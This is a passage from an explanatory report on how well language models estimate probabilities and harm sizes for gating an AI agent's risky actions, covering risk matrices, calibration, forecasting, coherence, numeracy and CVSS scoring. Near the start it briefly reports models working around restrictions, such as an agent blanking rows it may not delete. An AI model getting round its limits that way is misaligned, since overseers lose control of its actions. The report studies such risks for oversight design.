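Defenders of estimates reply that the unstated estimates behind a company's rules can contradict one another. Suppose a company requires a $25 review before its agent sends any email that could cost $500, but lets the agent delete old backups without one, even though a mistaken deletion could cost $200,000. The first rule saves money only if more than 5% of the emails would go wrong, and the second only if fewer than one in 8,000 deletions would. The people who wrote the rules may believe neither figure. Writing the probabilities down would expose the mismatch and later show whose judgement had been wrong.

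Rules also fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A ban on deleting a table doesn't stop an agent from overwriting every row with blanks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its models worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks any action nobody thought to list, but some of those actions are harmless.

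Even a complete list can't separate good uses of a tool from bad ones. NEXUS had this problem on the AgentHarm benchmark, where it flagged harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. A company could send every use of such a tool to a person for review, but an engineer who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. Some designers would keep the rules and use estimates only to add reviews.

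### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix as a compromise, to take account of risk without claiming to know exact probabilities. They rate the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, and a table turns each pair of ratings into a priority. These priorities can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a company rates a likelihood of at least 1% or a loss of at least $10,000 as high. An action gets high priority if both ratings are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. The company's agent is about to take two actions.

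| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Priority | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a settings file | 2% | $12,000 | high | $240 |
| Merge two customer databases | 0.9% | $500,000 | medium | $4,500 |

The company would review the settings file first, even though the merger's expected harm is almost 19 times as large. This happens because 0.9% and 2% fall in different bands, while $12,000 and $500,000 fall in the same one.

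Moving the boundaries can fix this pair but not the underlying problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why, following a proof by the risk analyst Tony Cox. On a graph of likelihood against severity, risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because the likelihood must fall as the loss grows to keep their product the same. A matrix's boundaries are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow these curves, and some cells with different priorities must contain risks with the same expected harm.

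Cox set three modest requirements for risk matrices. Every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one, a gradual rise in likelihood and severity must not jump straight from bottom to top, and equal risks must get equal ratings as far as the grid allows. For a matrix with three bands on each scale and three priorities, only one arrangement meets all three. It gives top priority only to risks in the highest band on both scales, and bottom priority to every risk in the lowest band on either. A very unlikely harm therefore gets the lowest priority, even if it is in the highest severity band. This suits agents poorly, because their most worrying actions are often those that rarely go wrong but do great damage when they do.

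Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Different users can also give the same risk opposite ratings. When severe harms tend to be unlikely and mild ones common, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and split both scales at 0.5. If the two scores for each risk always add up to 0.75, a risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 gets low priority, and its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 gets medium priority, but its expected harm is only 0.09. Every medium-priority risk in this example has a lower expected harm than every low-priority one, so a company that followed the matrix would always deal with the smaller risk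 first.

A company with usable figures for likelihood and loss can avoid these errors by multiplying the figures before sorting the results into bands. If it has no figures it trusts, its ratings are only opinions about which actions need an engineer, and it could write those opinions directly into its list of rules.

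## Are the stated probabilities accurate and consistent?

An operator can check a model's probabilities in two ways. They can use recorded outcomes to see whether events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. They can also ask the model related questions and see whether its answers are consistent. For example, its probabilities that a migration will fail and that it will succeed should add up to 100%. The
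second check needs no outcomes, so the operator can run it before the agent has done anything.

### Calibration on uncertain outcomes

Most tests of language models use questions with a definite answer, where a model that knew enough could always be certain. Migrations are different, because two scripts that look the same to the model can have different outcomes. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on this kind of uncertainty. For each of 160,000 people from a US census survey, they gave the model ten facts, including age, sex and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. People who share all ten facts often have different incomes, so the correct probability is often far from 0 and 1.

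The models' token probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. For GPT-4o mini, they had an AUROC of 0.85 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24. When Cruz and colleagues asked the model to state a probability instead, its ECE fell to 0.05 and its AUROC fell slightly, to 0.83. They traced much of the problem to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which pushed token probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the outcome was uncertain. Asking for a number helped most of the tuned models, but Llama 3 70B's ECE barely improved (0.27 to 0.25) and Yi 34B's got worse (0.19 to 0.22). A conventional statistical model fitted to 1.5 million census records did better than all of them, with an ECE that rounded to zero and an AUROC of 0.90.

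Later models state better probabilities, but their confidence still doesn't match the difficulty of the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones.

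One of the six sets, LifeEval, measures this effect. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability for any prediction, so the researchers could grade each figure without waiting for an outcome. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they gave 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much less than the true probability did. An agent with the same weakness would ask for too few reviews of difficult actions and too many of simple ones.

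On LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE (0.025) and Claude Haiku 3 the highest (0.267). Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was 80% in predictions that had a 53% chance of being right. The two groups also differ in size and age, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that some newer models were less well calibrated than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

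### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting resembles an agent's problem more than answering exam questions does, because the answer doesn't exist yet. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had agents forecast 287 events as if the date were 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The agents could search a news archive and the web, and a filter withheld pages containing anything published after 1 July. The outcomes were all known by the time of the test, so the researchers could score the forecasts at once.

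They report a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Brier Index without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 |
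| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 |

GPT-6 Astra's 58.4 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.173, a squared error about 31% lower than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Nobody could have known most of these outcomes in advance, so a reduction of that size is not necessarily poor. On the 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, a prediction market, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, so they were about as good as the combined judgement of people betting their own money. Without search, every model did worse than the market.

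Models that read more pages generally gained more from searching. Kimi K3 gained 5.8 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without search, read less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points. Jev and StartLux-Decision, both trained to give calibrated probabilities, answered without searching and scored close to 50.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were within a point of each other on the Brier Index, but their calibration errors with search were 0.058 and 0.110. If the test's 287 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a calibration error of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's calibration was therefore about as good as this test can detect, while chance alone is unlikely to explain Claude's error.

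The models did well on average but made some large mistakes. On 76 of the questions, about a quarter, their average performance was worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. On some of these, the models followed a prevailing forecast that was wrong, such as a consensus estimate for a film's opening weekend that was too high, and treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes. In other cases, they applied a fact to the wrong event, such as using one coin's production schedule to predict another's.

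When a model is trained to give good probabilities, the errors that remain can depend on the scoring rule used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasting models trained with five different proper scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and the best ranking, but the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. An operator therefore can't tell how well calibrated a model is just from knowing that its vendor used a proper scoring rule.

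### How pooled figures hide errors

Calibration also depends on the task. Jev's ECE ranged from 0.034 to 0.290 across the six datasets that Messoudi and Mansar used. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to turn police descriptions of Texas road crashes into coded records. Tang and Zheng report a comparison with 2,416 human judgements, in which Jev's probabilities implied that the coded features were present 4.8% of the time, but the human coders found them 2.7% of the time. An expected harm calculated from such probabilities would be almost 80% too high.

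The same comparison gave a calibration slope of 1.63. The slope is the number that multiplies the log-odds to make them match the outcomes, like the a in Platt scaling. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are too close to 50%. Applying a slope of 1.63 alone would change an estimate of 10% to 2.7% and one of 90% to 97.3%. Recalibration cut the calibration error on held-out records by a factor of 3.3.

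A model's probabilities can look highly accurate overall even when they are wrong for every kind of case. Suppose a model gives a 4% chance of harm to each of 2,000 actions by an agent, half of them edits to settings files and half merges of customer records.

| Action | Cases | Estimated harm rate | Harmful cases | Actual harm rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a settings file | 1,000 | 4% | 10 | 1% | 0.03 |
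| Merge customer records | 1,000 | 4% | 70 | 7% | 0.03 |
| All actions | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 4% | 0 |

The estimates are too high for the edits and too low for the merges. These errors cancel in the total, so an operator who looked only at the pooled ECE would see no reason to change anything. If each harm costs $500 and a review costs $25, a review is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 5%. The estimates are all below that threshold, so the agent reviews nothing and the harms cost $40,000. Reviewing only the merges would cost $25,000, and the ten harmful edits would add $5,000, for a total of $30,000.

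This happened with real data in *Just Ask Jev* by Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026). They tested whether Jev could detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including deception, leaks of private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Jev's ECE was 0.047 when they pooled the benchmarks, but the median was 0.168 when they calculated it for each benchmark separately. Many of the benchmarks are small, but chance would account for a median of only 0.074.

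Most of the error came from misjudging how common the misbehaviour was. On a typical benchmark, Jev's average probability was 0.125 away from the actual rate. It still ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, and keeping only the more confident half of its decisions raised the median accuracy from 79% to 93%. Trying to correct the rates without labels made detection worse. Choosing a threshold from ten labelled cases raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793, but slightly lowered the score on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels. On those benchmarks, even a threshold fitted on half of the cases did no better than the default of 0.5.

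Pooling can also hide how much human checking is needed. Tang and Zheng report that in the crash study, people needed to review only 0.8% of all flagged records to make 90% of the flags correct, but up to 72% of those for a single variable. Pooling may also hide differences between groups of people. Cruz and colleagues found that the tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people an average score 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income.

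### Confidence and commitment

A model's stated confidence may measure something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. First, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would come next. Then it saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

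Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted each of two things, whether the model would commit to the answer and whether the answer was correct, and subtracted one AUROC from the other:

gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness.

If confidence reflects only correctness, it should predict commitment no better than it predicts correctness, so the gap between the two should be near zero. Four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answered two sets of questions. The median gap was 0.20 for confidence stated as a number and 0.02 for token probabilities after a temperature correction. Stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Kumaran found the same pattern in the stated confidence of four reasoning models.

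The gap could arise even if a model's confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence will predict whether it commits to an answer better than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the confidence ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. In Gemma 4, changing the model's internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it committed. Whichever explanation is right, stated confidence in these tests predicted commitment better than correctness.

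This is compatible with the better calibration that Cruz and colleagues found when they asked for a number, because stated probabilities can be right on average and still do little to identify the wrong answers. In an extreme example, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a task about judging authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher for wrong answers.

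Models are also more confident in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers both as the model's own reply and as a user's message. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

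None of these experiments asked an agent to rate an action it had planned, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Suppose an agent writes a migration script, decides to run it, and then puts the chance of failure at 1%. If that figure mostly reflects how ready the agent is to go ahead, it isn't an independent check on the decision. The agent would tend to give low probabilities of failure to actions it was about to take, and the action threshold would stop few of them. Having a separate model rate the script, without telling it that an agent has already approved it, would partly address this. The operator could also check whether past scripts that failed had received higher probabilities of failure than scripts that worked.

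### Whether related answers fit together

Researchers test coherence by asking a model several questions whose answers must be consistent. Li and colleagues used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. For 100 of the texts, the labels described whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each label, the researchers asked the model whether that label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which of the three applied, making ten questions per text.

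If the ten answers are coherent, the probabilities of "X" and "not X" add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of the three labels. The researchers asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B the same questions and compared Qwen's token probabilities with its stated ones. The table covers 480 pairs, each consisting of a statement and its denial.

| | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
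| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's answers vary slightly when it gets the same request twice, but this variation would account for a distance of only 0.013. Qwen's two sets of figures tended to err in opposite directions, so part of the incoherence comes from the way the researchers obtained the probability. Other models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its denial added up to almost exactly 1.

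A program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both the statement and its denial in 31 of Jev's pairs, and reject both in 196 of the pairs from Qwen's token probabilities. For the label "entailment", which means that the second sentence follows from the first, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its denial. If a model gave a migration a 0.11 probability of being safe and a 0.42 probability of being unsafe, both would be below the threshold, so a program that checked the first would call an engineer, while one that checked the second would run the script.

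Smaller inconsistencies matter when the threshold is low. With a threshold of 5%, as for the settings files and customer records, a model might give 0.08 to "the migration will fail" and 0.97 to "the migration will succeed". The first answer would trigger a review, but the second implies a 3% chance of failure, so the script would run. Jev's inconsistencies were smallest when its answers were near 0 or 1. On average, the sum of its two answers differed from 1 by 0.142 when its answer to the first question was between 0.3 and 0.7, and by 0.018 when that answer was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Even 0.018 is 36 times the original migration's threshold of 0.0005.

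Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Exactly one label applies to each text, so the probabilities should have averaged one third, but they averaged 0.38. The researchers could therefore tell, without knowing which labels were correct, that Jev overestimates the probability of such statements on average. If an operator asked separately about three mutually exclusive outcomes of a migration and multiplied each probability by the harm that outcome would cause, an excess of this size would raise the calculated expected harm by about 14%.

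Asking Jev to choose among the three labels makes its probabilities add up to 1 but doesn't make them accurate. They differed from its yes/no answers by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the yes/no answers to add up to 1 didn't reduce the difference. Tang and Zheng describe another study, which simulated a population's answers, where rescaled yes/no probabilities were much better calibrated than those from a single choice. An operator should therefore set the threshold using the same form of question the agent will ask.

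Probabilities should also be consistent across different amounts. For example, a loss can't be more likely to exceed $50,000 than to exceed $10,000. In an experiment that Tang and Zheng cite, Jev's probabilities for a series of numerical thresholds broke this kind of rule in 25 of 48 groups of questions.

A model can pass all these coherence tests and still be useless. Model B in the ten-migration example would, because it gave every migration the same score. An operator can therefore use the tests to reject a model, but needs data on outcomes to show that a model is useful.

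### Splitting a decision into stages

A program may split a decision into steps, for example by first asking what kind of problem a command might cause and then which particular problem. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested whether this gives the same answer as asking a single question. Jev and Laya, a small open typed model, classified 2,500 short texts from three datasets. One of these, CLINC150, contains customer requests with 150 possible purposes, grouped into ten areas such as banking.

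Joy asked each model to choose among all the purposes, then to choose an area, and then to choose a purpose within each area in turn. The staged probability of a purpose is

P(area) × P(purpose, assuming that area).

For a coherent model, this equals the probability from the single question. The probabilities of the purposes within an area should also add up to the probability of that area. To measure the disagreement, Joy calculated the share of probability that would have to move between areas to make the two sets of answers match. This share averaged 22% to 35% for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% for Laya.

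| Accuracy (%) | Jev, single question | Jev, staged | Laya, single question | Laya, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (factual questions) | 72.2 | 60.4 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| CLINC150 (customer requests) | 91.0 | 68.1 | 23.1 | 44.4 |
| MASSIVE (voice commands) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 23.8 | 33.0 |

Splitting the decision made Jev less accurate on all three datasets and Laya more accurate. Most of Jev's errors came from choosing the area. On CLINC150, it picked the wrong area for 317 of the 1,000 requests, and the right area but the wrong purpose for only 37. One customer asked for help paying an electricity bill. Given all 150 purposes, Jev correctly gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.00. When asked for the area, it gave the highest probability to "utility", which is a reasonable reading, but the dataset lists bill payments under banking. Jev gave banking a probability of 0, so the staged probability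 of "pay bill" was also 0, and the final answer was "calculator".

The same thing could happen in an agent's risk check. The first question might be whether a command threatens security, privacy or stored data. If the model gives stored data a probability of 0, the multiplication removes every kind of data loss from the expected harm, even if the model's answer to the second question is correct and certain.

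Joy's stages changed the instructions and the number of options as well as the structure, so the study can't show which change made the results worse. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better probabilities. On MASSIVE, the staged method raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points, but its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.124. An operator choosing between one question and two would need to compare both the accuracy and the calibration of the two versions on the same recorded cases.

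## Can models judge how large a harm would be?

Expected harm depends on the size of the harm, H, as well as its probability. To estimate H for a failed migration, a model must read numbers correctly, for example by recognizing that $1.2 million is more than $900,000. Current models do this well. A model must also estimate quantities it hasn't been given, such as the cost of an outage. The better models often make reasonable central estimates, but their ranges are far too narrow. Some systems ask for a severity rating instead, such as 7 out of 10. Researchers have mostly compared these ratings with human ratings, and hardly ever with real losses.

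### Reading and comparing numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, often splitting one number into several. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of 100400, which standard tokenizers split into "100" and "400". Nothing in the first token shows that it stands for a hundred thousand, so the model has to learn that from context. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a well-known error, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the same cause. The tokenizer splits the two numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", and the model compares 11 with 9.

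Frontier models have largely overcome such errors. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all made no mistakes when sorting lists, finding the largest or smallest number, or choosing the interval that contained a number. They also did very well at addition and averages.

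Multiplication, division and powers were harder. Without extended reasoning, no model scored above 60% on these tasks, where the score is roughly the share of the 15 digits a model gets right before its first error. Extended reasoning helped a lot, but each calculation then used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. This weakness should rarely affect an agent's decision, because multiplying a probability by a loss needs only two or three correct digits, and ordinary code can do the multiplication anyway.

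Small models still have trouble comparing two numbers written in different formats. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. GPT-4.1 got 94% right, but seven open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters got 50% to 70%, where guessing would get 50%. The small models' internal activity did contain the answer, since a simple classifier trained on it picked the larger number at least 93% of the time. Fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

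Models make similar errors with units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had seven open models compare pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when the larger was less than about 1.6 times the smaller. The models seemed to rely more on comparing the numerals and the units separately than on converting both quantities to the same unit. One of the models was Qwen3-4B, and the typed decision model JevLite uses a fine-tuned version of it. An operator who gives amounts to a model of that size should write them all in the same unit and format.

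Irrelevant figures may be a bigger problem for an agent, because incident reports contain many of them. The numeracy survey cites a 2024 study in which adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems cut some models' performance by up to 65%. Kreitner and colleagues tested models on calculations alone, so their results don't show whether newer models still have this problem.

### Estimating quantities that nobody has published

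*OPENESTIMATE* tests whether models can estimate real quantities they are unlikely to have seen. Renda, Ross and Andreas filtered three datasets by randomly chosen conditions and calculated averages for the groups that remained. One statistic was the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. Of the 178 statistics, 43 were about jobs, 61 about company finance and 74 about health. For each, the model had to give a probability distribution for the true value.

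The researchers compared these estimates with ones based on a few real records, such as an estimate of the group's average from five companies drawn at random. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, all since overtaken by newer ones. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of the five-record estimates, and some were much larger. The researchers judged a model's estimate to be worth about as much as five real observations.

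The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the sample's, and how often combining the two gave a closer estimate than the sample alone.

| Subject | Records in the sample | Model beats sample (%) | Model plus sample beats sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 37.0 | 71.4 |
| Jobs | 30 | 8.7 | 70.5 |
| Company finance | 5 | 50.8 | 69.6 |
| Company finance | 30 | 50.8 | 81.6 |
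| Health | 5 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| Health | 30 | 37.8 | 50.4 |

On company finance, the model did as well against an average of thirty records as against an average of five. A likely reason is that a few companies raise enormous sums, so even an average of thirty records can mislead. The costs of software failures are probably skewed in the same way. If so, even a company with thirty recorded incidents could benefit from combining a model's estimate with its own records.

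The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A model's narrower distributions tended to be more accurate on the health questions, but not reliably on those about jobs or company finance. The models also tended to guess too high, since more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions. The researchers tried changing the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the way they asked for a distribution on two models, and none of these changes made an important difference.

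Llama 3.1 8B misread the units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models', and the researchers left it out of the main accuracy comparison. The researchers' instructions to the models also warned against a mistake with the lognormal distribution, whose first parameter is the logarithm of the median. If a model enters 30 for a median of $30, the resulting median is e³⁰ dollars, or about $10 trillion. An operator can avoid this by asking for percentiles in dollars and calculating the parameters with ordinary code.

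### How often the ranges contain the truth

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. For each question, the model gave an estimate and a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. There are few direct figures for 90% ranges, but a consistent model would make them narrower than its 95% ranges, so they should contain the true value even less often.

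More capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23%, and its ranges contained the true value 43% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 91% and 10%. More reasoning effort made the ranges somewhat wider overall, but didn't consistently improve accuracy or calibration. GPT-5.2 did become more accurate, with its median error falling from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort.

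Models underestimated the share of Americans with a given health condition or habit. Their median answer was 18%, while the median correct answer was 40%. Renda and colleagues asked different questions based on the same health survey and found that models tended to overestimate. An operator therefore can't correct the bias with a factor taken from someone else's study.

Web search didn't fix the errors either. In a small follow-up test, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, and the difference was not statistically significant. Search had clearly helped models forecast news events, for which they could find relevant articles, but here they had to estimate averages that nobody had calculated.

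Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to widen new ranges. A company with records of past incidents could use the same method.

1. For each incident, take the true cost y, the model's estimate m and the width w of its range.
2. Calculate the error relative to the width, s = |y − m| / w.
3. Sort the n values of s from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. Call it q.
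4. For a new case, replace the model's range with m ± q × w.

With 39 incidents, q is the 38th value. Suppose q is 2.5, and the model estimates that the next failure will cost $12,000, with a range from $8,000 to $18,000. The new range is $12,000 ± $25,000, or −$13,000 to $37,000. A cost can't be negative, so applying the method to the logarithms of the costs would be better. The company needs at least 19 incidents, because with fewer, the required position is past the end of the list.

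After this correction, most of the ranges in the study contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Like the threshold methods based on recorded outcomes, the correction works only if new cases resemble the old ones. It also doesn't show how far outside the range the remaining 5% of values may fall, and those values can account for most of the average.

### How a narrow range distorts expected harm

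Suppose a model gives $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the cost of a failed migration. A lognormal distribution fits these figures exactly. In this distribution, the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation σ is

σ = ln(100,000 / 10,000) / 1.645 = 1.40.

The average cost is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). This comes to $10,000 × 2.66, or about $26,600.

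Now suppose the model's median is right but the true spread on the logarithmic scale is twice as wide, so σ is 2.80. The average is then $10,000 × 50.4, or about $504,000, and the model's estimate is too low by a factor of 19. If an engineer's review costs $25, the agent would skip it whenever the chance of failure was below about one in 1,070, when the limit should be about one in 20,000.

An error of this size may not look serious to an operator who checks the ranges, because the range from $1,000 to $100,000 would still contain 59% of the real costs. None of the models Hobor and colleagues tested reached 59%, even with ranges that should have been wider.

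The shortcut for estimating an average from three percentiles is also inaccurate when the spread is this wide. It gives about $25,000 for the model's figures, close to the correct $26,600. But the true percentiles would be $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and for those it gives about $191,000, less than half the real average.

Limiting the damage helps much more. If no failure could cost more than $100,000, the average would be about $21,000 under the model's distribution and $33,000 under the true one, so the error would shrink from a factor of 19 to 1.6. Capping the payments an agent can make, or the number of records it can change at once, therefore makes the decision much less sensitive to a bad range. A limit of $10 million would help less, because the true average would still be more than nine times the model's.

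### Severity scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates security flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs to log in and how much confidential data the flaw exposes. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score, which falls into one of five levels, from "None" to "Critical".

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models short descriptions of more than 31,000 published flaws and asked them the eight questions. GPT-5 did best overall. For six of the questions, the table compares GPT-5 with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

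| Question | Most common answer (% correct) | GPT-5 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| How does the attacker reach the system? | 72.7 | 88.0 |
| Is the attack complex? | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| What access rights does the attacker need? | 49.5 | 71.6 |
| Must a user do something? | 63.3 | 89.0 |
| Can the damage cross a security boundary? | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| How much confidential data is exposed? | 45.4 | 76.1 |

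The models tended to get the same flaws wrong, so combining their answers helped little. Many of the descriptions lacked the information needed to answer the questions. Human scores are also an unreliable standard. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same flaws again. The review *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) adds that matching published scores mostly shows that a model has learned the scoring system, not that it judges severity better than an analyst.

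Models do worse on the long reports that companies receive than on short descriptions. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 but none from 2026, on 240 reports from a bug bounty platform, where outside researchers report flaws for a reward. The vendor and the researcher had agreed on a CVSS score for each report. The models scored the reports with up to four kinds of prompt. The best combination of model and prompt gave the correct severity level for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "Medium" would have been correct for 39.2%. The smallest average error was 1.58 points, compared with 0.61 points for GPT-4o on short descriptions in an earlier test that *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites.

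Most of the errors were overestimates. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one scored 91% of them too high. When the prompt included an example report, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as low severity.

Feng and colleagues trace this to the way people write such reports. Researchers usually earn more for severe flaws, so they describe what a flaw "could lead to", and models score that possible consequence as if the report had demonstrated it. Models also assume the worst case when information is missing, and mistake extensive damage for damage that crosses a security boundary. In one report, a user could change an account's email address without a password. A newer frontier model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, a claim that wasn't in the report, and scored the flaw 6.1. It scored the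 flaw 4.2 when Feng and colleagues separated the report writer's claims from the observed effect. They tested this separation on only four reports, and the two published human scores differed on three of them.

*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect with news headlines. On a five-point severity scale, models rated versions that combined emotional wording with an approximate quantity 0.65 to 0.88 points higher than objective versions.

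Feng and colleagues also point out that one plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high severity score, while justifying a low one takes evidence that no such route exists. The description of a migration rarely contains that evidence. A model may therefore rate most migrations as serious, and its ratings would then be little help in deciding which ones an engineer should review.

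Even a perfectly accurate CVSS score could not replace H in the p × H rule, because a score of 10 doesn't mean twice the loss of a 5. The base score also doesn't account for where the flaw is, so the same flaw gets the same score on a test server and on a database of customer payments.

### Ratings of medical urgency

Hospitals sort emergency patients by urgency, a process called triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the doctors who had assessed 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The two best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, assigned the same urgency level as the doctor 61.7% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.467, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This statistic counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

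*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that newer models did much better than older ones on written scenarios about breathing problems. It compared 150 responses from each model with answers fixed in advance.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
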